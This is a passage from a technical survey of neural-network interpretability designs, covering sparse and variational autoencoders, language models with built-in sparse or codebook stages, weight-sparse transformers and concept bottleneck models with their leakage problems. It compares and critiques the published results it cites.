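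A threshold can also adapt to the size of the noise. Suppose σ is 1 and all 2,048 features have a mean of zero on some token. A threshold of 1 would let through about 325 of them by chance, but a threshold of 3 would let through about three. A feature with a mean of 5 would still exceed the higher threshold about 98% of the time. TopK with k = 256 would let through 256 features regardless of the noise. However, a high threshold also removes features that are present but weak.

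Thresholds can fix the mismatch with the prior as well. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (2022) proposes drawing latents from a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution and then applying soft thresholding, which sets small values to zero and shrinks larger ones. With the Laplacian, this gives a "spike-and-slab" distribution, with some probability at exactly zero and the rest spread over other values. If the Laplacian is centred on zero with a scale of 1, a threshold of 2 sets about 86% of the samples to zero. The threshold therefore directly controls how sparse the latents are, which a standard normal prior does not.

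### A hybrid with learned noise

Lu and colleagues also combine the two kinds of autoencoder, but their model, VAEase, learns a separate σ for each latent and input. They designed it because ordinary variational autoencoders tend to use the same active latents for every input.

In these models, an inactive latent matches the prior, with a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, so the decoder receives pure noise from it. A linear decoder can block this noise only by setting its weights for that latent to zero. But it uses the same weights for every input, so the latent becomes unavailable even on inputs where it would be useful. An ordinary sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because its inactive latents are zero.

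VAEase multiplies each sampled latent by one minus its noise level before passing it to the decoder:

z̃ⱼ = (1 − σⱼ) zⱼ

If σ is 1, the decoder receives exactly zero. If σ is 0.1 and the mean is 2, it receives about 1.8, with noise of only 0.09. The noise level therefore acts as a gate that opens and closes separately for each input. Baker and Li's model can't do this because its σ is fixed.

With the gate, σ affects the decoder's input directly as well as through the sampled latent, so the average KL penalty no longer bounds the information that reaches the decoder. It still bounds the information in the sampled latent. For example, if a latent has a mean of 0 on every input, with σ = 1 on half of them and σ = 0.5 on the rest, the average penalty is about 0.16 nats. But the decoder receives exactly zero when σ = 1 and almost always a nonzero value when σ = 0.5. This difference distinguishes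 the two cases, which gives the decoder 0.69 nats of information. The paper doesn't discuss this problem, which would matter to anyone using nats to measure what the representation contains.

In the theory behind VAEase, the noise in active latents shrinks towards zero as reconstruction improves. Baker and Li hoped that noise would push features apart, but in VAEase it is meant to help training find a good sparse code. Lu and colleagues analyse a simplified case with a single data point and a decoder that can only rescale d fixed perpendicular directions. In this case, they prove that VAEase has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder can have 2ᵈ separate minima for some data points. With ten directions, training could settle in any of 1,024 places.

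### Sparser codes on language-model activations

Lu and colleagues first tested the models on artificial data drawn from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents for the three subspaces. The ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 for each, about the total needed for all three, as one would expect if it couldn't switch latents off for individual inputs. A TopK autoencoder with k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7, because it didn't use the same four latents for every input from a subspace.

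They then used about 2.1 million activations from an intermediate layer of a Pythia model, and 200,000 text embeddings of Yelp reviews:

| Model | Pythia: error | Pythia: active latents | Yelp: error | Yelp: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, penalty on the sum | 46.2 | 38.2 | 0.224 | 61.9 |
| Sparse, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 | 0.230 | 56.0 |
| Sparse, TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 | 0.217 | 30.0 |
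| Ordinary variational | 48.0 | 87.9 | 0.277 | 90.0 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 | 0.187 | 16.7 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents on both datasets. On the Pythia activations, it used a quarter fewer latents than TopK and had 12% less error. Results on images were closer. On MNIST digits, VAEase used 16.2 latents and TopK used 16.0, but VAEase had slightly less error. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, VAEase used 12.4 latents and TopK used 15.0, but VAEase had more error.

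These results show that a probabilistic design can produce sparser codes, but they don't isolate the effect of the noise. VAEase computes σ with a second encoder, which gives it a separate way to control whether a latent is active. A noise-free autoencoder with a learned gate might benefit in the same way, but the comparison doesn't include one. Active latents are also harder to compare across models than the table suggests, because the researchers identified them by noise level in the variational models and by activation size in the sparse ones.

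The dictionaries were also unusually small. Each model had 300 latents for Pythia's 512-dimensional activations, whereas interpretability researchers normally use dictionaries several times wider than the activations. This experiment can't show whether VAEase would keep its advantage at that scale.

Lu and colleagues counted active latents on the assumption that fewer are easier to explain, and did not try to explain the language model. They compared active latents with class labels for the images. On FashionMNIST, the sets of active latents for two images differed by an average of 0.68 latents when the images belonged to the same class, and by 2.11 when they didn't. On MNIST, the averages were 0.31 and 0.49. Training used no labels, so the choice of active latents reflects something people recognise about the images, especially in FashionMNIST, though this comparison doesn't establish what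 any one latent represents.

### Noise in the selection step

Another option is to make the selection step random instead of adding noise to the values it compares. The model would then learn each feature's probability of being active. When the input clearly indicates whether a feature should be active, the model could move this probability close to 0 or 1, and the selection would hardly vary. With noise of a fixed size, the only way to reduce this variation is to make the means larger.

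In *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) add random gates to a TopK autoencoder. The gates use the Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth approximation of a coin flip whose odds gradient descent can adjust. During training, the gates can occasionally let through a feature that TopK would normally leave out. The reconstruction error then provides a signal that can make the feature more useful, which may prevent it from dying.

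On activations from GPT-2 and Qwen3, this method gave a consistently better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the baselines when few features were active, and it kept more of the dictionary in use. The size of an activation also corresponded more closely to the model's confidence that the feature was present. This could help people interpret individual activations, but it doesn't mean the features themselves have clearer meanings.

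The evidence against noise in the feature values comes from one layer in each of two small language models. Other layers may have larger gaps between feature values, and a smaller σ would disturb the selection less. The dictionaries were also trained after the language models, so the models can't adapt to them. If the noisy stage were part of the network from the start of training, earlier layers could learn to make the important features stand out more, which might make selection more stable.

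## Wide sparse stages built into language models

A sparse autoencoder added after training does not change the language model, so its features may differ from the ones the model uses. Several groups have instead trained language models with a wide, sparse stage inside each layer. Each stage has hundreds or thousands of units, but only a few are active on any one token. It has no noise and no KL penalty, so it is the main alternative to the narrow variational latent. The units of these models are often more specific than those of ordinary models, and in the best comparison they are much easier to label. However, the models either predict less well or take far more compute to train.

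### Codebooks

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes an early design of this kind. A codebook is a learned list of vectors called codes. The stage compares its input with every code, selects the k codes closest to it in direction, and outputs their sum. A code is either on or off, so unlike an SAE feature, it has no weak activity to explain.

A codebook limits how much information passes through the stage without adding noise. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, the stage can transmit at most ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats per token. This limit also holds at test time, whereas the limit on a variational latent disappears when the noise is switched off.

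Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to Transformers and fine-tuned the whole network. They placed the codebooks on the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks or both, just before the output joins the residual stream. They first tested the method on random walks among 100 numbered states, artificial data for which the right features are known. Some codes were active only on particular states, and they detected those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same recall. Replacing the codes in the feed-forward layers with those of another state moved the model's predictions almost entirely to that state.

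The tests of individual codes used a model with one active code per codebook. Only 63.7% of that model's moves between states were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original model and 95.8% for a version with 128 active codes.

Codebooks also clearly weakened a 410-million-parameter model of Wikipedia text. With eight active codes on each attention head, its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as that of an ordinary 160-million-parameter model (2.72). Steering worked well as measured by a word-based classifier that counted how many texts mentioned a topic. Activating football codes raised the share of texts mentioning football from 7.5% to 47.5% when each replaced one of the eight active codes in its head, and to 95% when it replaced all eight. However, replacing all eight also removes the rest of the head's output, and the classifier doesn't measure whether the text gets worse in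 other ways.

### Sparse hidden states

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied sparsity to the hidden state that each layer passes to the next. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps only the 64 largest of the state's 1,024 or 2,048 values. This restriction takes effect gradually over the first fifth of training.

Because every layer uses the same coordinates, researchers can follow one coordinate through the network and through training. Early in training, for example, coordinate 894 responded to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers.

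Takahashi and colleagues measured how selective the units are by calculating the entropy of each unit's activity over the vocabulary. A unit that is equally active on eight tokens and inactive on the rest has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.1, and activity spread over more tokens gives a higher value. In the 24-layer models, the average entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers. In the ordinary model, it was about 9.4 in the first few layers and 8 to 9 near the output. The average rose sharply in the sparse models' last two layers, where the restriction doesn't apply.

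Unlike the KL and energy statistics that Ruffenach reports, this measure depends on which tokens activate a unit, so it is evidence of specialisation. The steering evidence is weaker because it consists of one sample text per concept, and amplifying the "number" unit produced little more than a string of number words.

The paper concludes that the restriction "does not materially degrade language-model performance". Its own results for the 24-layer models with 1,024 coordinates contradict this:

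| Test | Ordinary model | Sparse model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 11.76 | 14.96 | – |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 56.27% | 30.51% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 32.11% | 25.95% | 25% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 48.93% | 49.57% | 50% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 31.61% | 33.32% | near 0% |

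On ARC-Easy, the ordinary model scored 31 points above guessing and the sparse model less than 6. The tie on WinoGrande is uninformative because neither model beat guessing. LAMBADA is the only test here on which the sparse model both clearly beat guessing and outscored the ordinary model, and at the larger width it fell behind there too.

The difference in perplexity amounts to 0.24 nats per token. The sparse model predicted slightly worse than a dense model with eight layers, a third as many, which reached a perplexity of 14.67. The same was true at a width of 2,048.

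### A sparse code before the feed-forward block

The largest of these models come from Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their ParityTransformer leaves the residual stream dense and places a sparse stage in front of every feed-forward block. In the two-level version, the stage works like this:

1. It treats each coordinate of its input as a first-level feature and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute values.
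2. Each of these 16 features has a fixed set of "children" among 32,768 second-level features. The stage scores only those children, by taking the dot product of each one's direction with the input, and keeps the 32 with the largest standardised scores.
3. It multiplies the direction of each of the 48 active features by its score and adds the results.
4. It rescales the sum to the length of the original input and sends it to the feed-forward block.

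The feed-forward block receives only the sparse code and the length of the input, a single number, so any other feature it uses must be in the code. Khasia's hybrid layer, by contrast, has a path around its latent. Mack and colleagues say there is "no hidden channel" into the feed-forward computation, which is right except for the length. This guarantee doesn't cover the whole layer, because attention reads the dense residual stream directly and the stream also runs past the feed-forward block to later layers.

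A wide stage normally needs a large learned dictionary in every layer. The ParityTransformer avoids this by computing each feature's direction from its index number. Ordinary TopK dictionaries would have increased the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 4.5 billion parameters and made each training step take about three times as long as in a dense model.

### Directions computed from a number

The values in every second-level direction have the same magnitude, so only their signs have to be worked out. In a toy version with four coordinates, each feature's number is written with two binary digits, and each coordinate is assigned a subset of those digits. The coordinate is positive if its assigned digits include an even number of ones, and negative if they include an odd number. This even-or-odd property is called parity.

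| Feature number | Checks no digits | Checks the second | Checks the first | Checks both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | + | + | + | + |
| 01 | + | − | + | − |
| 10 | + | + | − | − |
| 11 | + | − | − | + |

Any two of these rows agree in two places and differ in two, so the four directions are perpendicular. Longer numbers give more directions than there are coordinates, so some must overlap. With 2,048 coordinates and 22 binary digits, the method can produce about 4.2 million directions. Mack and colleagues prove that the dot product of any two has a magnitude of at most about 0.045. Random directions typically overlap by half that much, but the worst pair among 32,768 random directions would overlap by about 0.13.

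The method also speeds up the search for children. Flipping a given set of digits in a feature's number multiplies its direction by a fixed pattern of signs. In the table, flipping both digits of 01 gives 10, and multiplying row 01 by row 11, coordinate by coordinate, gives row 10. All parents can therefore share one small matrix for scoring their children. In the three-level version, each parent has 256 children, so finding the second-level features means computing at most 4,096 scores instead of 32,768.

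These directions are fixed during training. The design relies on the hypothesis that a network will assign meaningful features to any set of nearly perpendicular directions, as long as it can use only a few at a time. Variational latents depend on noise to favour some axes over others, whereas here the designers choose the axes, and the limit on active features stops the network from mixing them freely.

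In early trials, as many as 90% of the features died. Mack and colleagues solved this by standardising each feature's score with a running mean and standard deviation. They also found that a feature's positive and negative activity usually had unrelated meanings, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, so they counted each sign as a separate feature.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

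Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained dense models of the same sizes until their validation loss was within about 1% of the ParityTransformers' loss, then fitted SAEs to the dense models. Matching the loss matters because a model might be easier to interpret just because it is less capable.

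These are two of the results for the larger models, on a standard set of tests for SAEs:

| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from only a few features. The ParityTransformer did slightly better on this test than a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries, from coarse to fine. It did clearly worse on labelling, so its features were harder to describe in words.

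It also showed almost no feature absorption, a common fault in SAEs. Absorption happens when a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature does, which would mislead anyone relying on the general feature's label. The tests include other measures, but their designers don't recommend them for models this small.

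The ParityTransformer in these tests was also trained with two extra losses. In pilot experiments, one had improved probing and the other had improved labelling. The version without them predicted better, with a loss of 2.808 instead of 2.842.

To reach equal loss, the larger ParityTransformer also needed far more training than its dense counterpart (20 billion tokens against 3 billion), so its built-in features had much longer to form. That could matter, because in another experiment, features from a small ParityTransformer trained on 20 billion tokens were generally better for finding the training documents behind a planted behaviour than features from one trained on 10 billion. SAEs on a dense model with the same amount of training would be a useful additional comparison, even though that model would have a lower loss.

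### Edits, steering and attention

The ParityTransformer's clearest advantage over the SAEs was in editing. Mack and colleagues used the same three kinds of task as Ahmad and colleagues: naming a recipient, choosing a pronoun and completing a year. For each pair of prompts, a search chose one, two or four features to edit to move the internal state for the first prompt towards the state for the second. On all three tasks, changing the answer to the intended one took fewer edits in the ParityTransformer than with the SAEs. The difference was smallest for naming the recipient, which depends mostly on attention.

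A single edit in the ParityTransformer could replace an active feature with a different one, while the same replacement in an SAE takes two edits, one to switch the old feature off and one to switch the new one on. This difference could explain part of the advantage. The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs per run, and the experiment measured whether the answer changed but not what else the edits affected.

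To test steering, the researchers chose 100 concepts, such as religion and space, and had a language model rate how strongly each appeared in the generated text and how fluent the text was. On a concept scale from 0 to 2, where 0.5 meant "very subtle hints", the highest average rating was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE, so on average neither model moved far towards the concept. Fluency fell more slowly in the ParityTransformer as steering grew stronger, probably because later sparse stages discard some of the disturbance. The ParityTransformer was steered at every layer and the SAE at only one, because each method worked best that way.

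Mack and colleagues also tried putting the stage before attention. The loss was similar, but the features looked harder to interpret, so they kept the stage only for feed-forward blocks. They give no figures for this. If the finding holds up, designs like Khasia's may have the same problem, since three of the five latents in each layer produce the queries, keys and values for attention.

### Separating sparsity from width

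A wide sparse stage has more units than an ordinary one and limits how many are active at once. Either difference could make its units easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) varied width and sparsity separately. They trained 35 small language models on children's stories, all with five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The feed-forward blocks had between 256 and 16,384 neurons, with a limit of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons per token, or no limit.

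They then ran a labelling test on 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. The score was the fraction of correct predictions, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per block | Active at once | Labelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
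| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |

Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by only 0.06, within the margin of error. Limiting the number of active neurons at the same width raised it by 0.20. Sparsity therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Every model used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, but the difference is large.

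Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability with all but 11 feed-forward neurons switched off. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to do the same, and the median was 12. Attention stayed intact, so these neurons aren't the whole mechanism. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

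This model's true units are known, so it also provides a rare check on post-hoc methods. An SAE was trained on one block's output with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The cosine similarity between each true neuron's output vector and the closest vector the SAE found averaged only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a block's output from its input, averaged 0.709. The SAE recovered the model's own units imperfectly even under these favourable conditions, which is a good argument for building the units into the model.

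The main limitation is scale, because a model trained on children's stories mostly has to represent simple things, such as loud noises, planning verbs and the moral at the end of a tale. Labelling scores may be lower in a model that has to represent more abstract ideas.

### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the connections between units sparse instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also mildly limited activity, to about a quarter of the units at each point. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many units.

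The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with equal training loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections:

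1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark.
2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to choose the closing mark.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier text. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

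For more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues report that concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran a broader test that doesn't begin with a chosen task. They set a single weight to zero, recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those positions as a short computer program. They then restored the weight only at the positions the program selected. The test required this to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else to undo no more than 25%. The program could select at most half of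 all positions, and the result had to hold on ten new samples of text.

Most nonzero weights in every model had no short description that passed. The share that did was 15% in the code model of Gao and colleagues, 9.6% in a sparse model of simple stories, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the story model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The two story models are the best comparison, since they differ mainly in sparsity. Individual weights tend to have larger effects in sparse models, which makes those effects easier to measure, but the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

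### The cost of training

All these designs lose predictive ability, need more training or need a larger model:

| Design | Cost relative to a dense model |
|---|---|
| Codebooks on attention heads, 410M parameters | Loss similar to a model with 160M parameters |
| TopK language model, 24 layers | Loss similar to a model with eight layers |
| Sparse Transformer | Eight times as many feed-forward neurons for equal loss |
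| ParityTransformer, 1.3B parameters | About 8 times the training time for equal loss |
| ParityTransformer, 205M parameters | About 14 times the training time for equal loss |
| Weight-sparse Transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for equal ability |

Mack and colleagues report that the ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as a dense model "at the 1.3B parameter scale", but their measurements suggest that this range covers both model sizes they tested. The larger model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as the dense one and took 1.22 times as long per token, so its training took about 8 times as long. For the smaller model, the factors were 9.4 and 1.47, or about 14 together. Most of the increase therefore comes from training on more tokens, which developers do only once. The relative increase was smaller for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish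 a trend.

The larger ParityTransformer cost about $640 to train. That is cheap for research, but an eightfold increase in training cost would be a serious obstacle for a company training a leading model.

Sparse weights are inefficient to compute with for a more basic reason. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

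They propose using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to produce the other type. A second edit of this kind had a weaker effect.

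The Sparse Transformer's drawback may be easier to accept. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from their 35 models that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the same loss. It is unknown whether this holds for larger models and more varied text.

### Narrow latents compared

None of these designs uses noise, so a layer can have interpretable units without it. The results also don't suggest that narrower layers are more interpretable. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse blocks of 8,192, the dense neurons mixed meanings. A typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, and one combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The dense block had both fewer neurons and no limit on activity, so this comparison doesn't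 isolate the effect of width. But Khasia's latents also have no limit on activity, and with only 128 coordinates they have even less room to keep features apart.

A narrow latent with 128 coordinates has far fewer units to study than a sparse block with 8,192 neurons. But for a single token, only eight of the sparse neurons are active, while all 128 coordinates of the narrow latent may contribute to the output. A wide sparse stage therefore makes any particular prediction easier to trace, but it is practical only if software does most of the labelling.

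The best results also came from stages with no path around the sparse units. In the Sparse Transformer, everything a feed-forward block writes comes from its active neurons, and in the ParityTransformer, everything the block reads comes from the sparse code. Listing the active units therefore accounts for that whole step, which isn't possible in Khasia's layer. Nobody has trained one of these models with and without such a path, so its effect on labelling or editing scores is unknown. Training Khasia's model with and without the block-diagonal path, and with and without a limit on active latents, would show how much each change helps.

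## Bottlenecks trained on named concepts

The sparse stages in the previous section, like variational latents, learn their units without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each unit represents. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose the concepts first and use labels during training to tie each coordinate to one of them. People can then often correct or steer the model by changing these named coordinates. However, a coordinate can carry information that its name doesn't cover. A KL penalty can reduce this problem, but it needs the same labels to do so.

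### Concepts before the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues applied an older idea to modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The network predicts a list of concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. To convert an ordinary network, they resized one layer to one unit per concept and added a loss for wrong concept predictions.

They tried this on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

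| Model | X-rays: error in severity grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Both halves trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concepts first, then the answer from predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concepts first, then the answer from true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the x-rays, but reduced it by two to seven points on the birds. Concepts were also easier to read from the bottleneck models, which got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, whereas linear probes on the standard network got 9% wrong.

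### Correcting a concept

Suppose that a simple model computes severity as

0.5 + 1.5 × (narrowed joint space) + 0.8 × (bone spur)

where each concept has a value between 0 and 1. For one x-ray, the model predicts 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for a spur, so the severity is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.52. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets that value to 0. The severity falls to 0.8. The model has no other route from the x-ray to the answer, so the correction takes full effect.

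Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting just two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the bird images rose little until they had corrected several groups of attributes, perhaps because they corrected the groups in random order and many were irrelevant to the bird pictured.

The bird results are also optimistic. Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority attribute labels for its species, so all crows are labeled as having black wings if most of them are. The simulated expert therefore supplied facts about the species, which the model was trying to predict.

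A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it improved when its concept predictions were corrected. Models whose second half was trained on true concepts improved most, although they were slightly less accurate before correction. In one x-ray model, trained with little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error.

In most of the bird models, the second half takes raw scores as input instead of converting them to probabilities first. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues set a corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Using probabilities instead made corrections work better but raised the error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

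### Leakage

In the arthritis example, the value for "bone spur" carried information only about bone spurs. Suppose instead that calcification also affects severity but isn't on the list of concepts. The network might then learn to output 0.6 for a spur without calcification and 1 for a spur with it. A radiologist who confirms a spur by changing 0.6 to 1 would unknowingly report calcification too, and raise the predicted severity by 0.32. This extra information in a concept's value is called leakage.

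In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that predicted concept probabilities can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using only images of other digits. A second network then classified the digits as odd or even from those two probabilities alone. Because the correct answer for both concepts was always "no", the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

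This happens because a probability reflects how close an image is to the boundary of a concept. A nine may look slightly more like a four than a zero does, so even tiny probabilities contain hints about the digit. The first network was trained without the odd-or-even task, so that task can't be why its probabilities contain those hints.

Training both halves together can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were true, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model labels and coordinates for only two. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third. Their true values allow an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two coordinates must also have carried information about the third concept.

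*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the graded values add about the answer once the yes-or-no concepts are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the graded values, and H the remaining uncertainty. In the three-concept experiment, c leaves 0.69 nats of uncertainty about y in half the cases and none in the rest, an average of 0.35 nats. The graded values removed nearly all of this uncertainty.

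*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on true concepts and another on predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts performs better, those concepts must contain extra information about the answer. The test can miss leakage between concepts, such as a "wing colour" coordinate that also records beak shape. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats leakage between concepts as separate from leakage of extra information about the answer.

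### Why simple repairs fall short

Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an additional, unlabelled coordinate for the missing concept. This coordinate didn't reliably represent that concept, and it sometimes encoded information about the labelled ones. They also tested a method that removes correlations between coordinates. They could still predict each concept from coordinates meant for others, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

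A more drastic fix is to round every concept to yes or no before predicting the answer. This removes the extra information in the exact values, but a long enough list of yes-or-no values can still reveal a good deal about the input. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this happened on simple images even when the concepts were random and meaningless. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) includes a case in which the classifier cannot detect one of the classes without that uncertainty.

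Removing all leakage also limits predictive performance if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the three-concept experiment, a model without leakage could not exceed an AUC of 0.875. *In Defense of Information Leakage* therefore argues for accepting some leakage. That may be reasonable when accuracy matters most, but a person who corrects a concept then needs to know what else the correction changes.

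### A KL penalty with labels

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the ordinary concept bottleneck design requires each coordinate to contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing anything else. A coordinate that encoded the whole input would still satisfy the requirement. To fix this, they use a variational latent with a KL penalty, which connects named concepts directly to the probabilistic bottlenecks in Transformer layers.

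The difference is in the prior. For a yes-or-no concept, the prior is a normal distribution centred on +3 when the concept is present and on −3 when it is absent. The penalty pulls the latent towards this prior. Both have a variance of 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between their means. When the concept is present, a latent mean of 2.4 gives a penalty of 0.18 nats, and a mean of −3 gives 18 nats.

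These targets prevent the rotation that a standard normal prior allows. If two concepts are both present, the target for their latents is (3, 3). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees moves this point to about (4.24, 0), which adds a penalty of 5.3 nats. The labels supply information that, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem, unlabelled data can't provide in general.

An ordinary squared error with the same targets would fix the same axes, so the noise isn't needed for that. The noise hides the small differences that remain in the means. If the means for a concept that is present vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, noise with a variance of 1 limits leakage to ½ ln(1.04) ≈ 0.02 nats. This limit no longer holds if someone reads the means without noise.

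Correction is also simpler because a person can set the latent to +3 or −3 instead of choosing a percentile. Almudévar and colleagues report better interpretability and more reliable interventions than with existing designs. But their version of the ordinary concept bottleneck lacks both the noise and the additional penalty, so its worse results can't be attributed to the missing noise alone. A noise-free model with the same targets would be a better control.

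### Uncertain concepts and correction

Noise in a latent doesn't necessarily measure uncertainty. Almudévar and colleagues fix the variance at 1 for every input, so a radiologist can't use it to see which concept predictions are uncertain. A radiologist could use well-calibrated probabilities for this. If the model gives 0.95 for narrowing and 0.5 for a spur, the spur is probably the one to check first. Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in a fixed or random order and suggested choosing the most informative corrections as future work.

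Calibration can therefore help a person decide which concepts to check without making the correction itself more effective, because the correction replaces the uncertain value. A correction can have a wider effect if the model also learns how concepts vary together. Almudévar and colleagues describe two extensions of this kind, autoregressive and stochastic concept bottlenecks.

For example, suppose the model's scores for a bone spur and for narrowing have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. If a radiologist raises the spur score by 3, the best estimate for narrowing rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the noise in each coordinate were independent, the narrowing estimate would not change. Modeling uncertainty can therefore, in principle, improve correction as well as calibration, but the improvement in correction comes from the correlations, which the diagonal latents in Khasia's layer leave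 out. Using the correlations could also make the narrowing estimate worse for an unusual patient who has a spur but no narrowing.

### Classifying text with named concepts

The obvious obstacle for language models is the cost of labels. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) avoided human labelling in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class of text, then used a separate model to score each text's similarity to each concept. The scores served as labels for a concept layer on top of RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. A sparse linear layer then predicted the class from the concepts.

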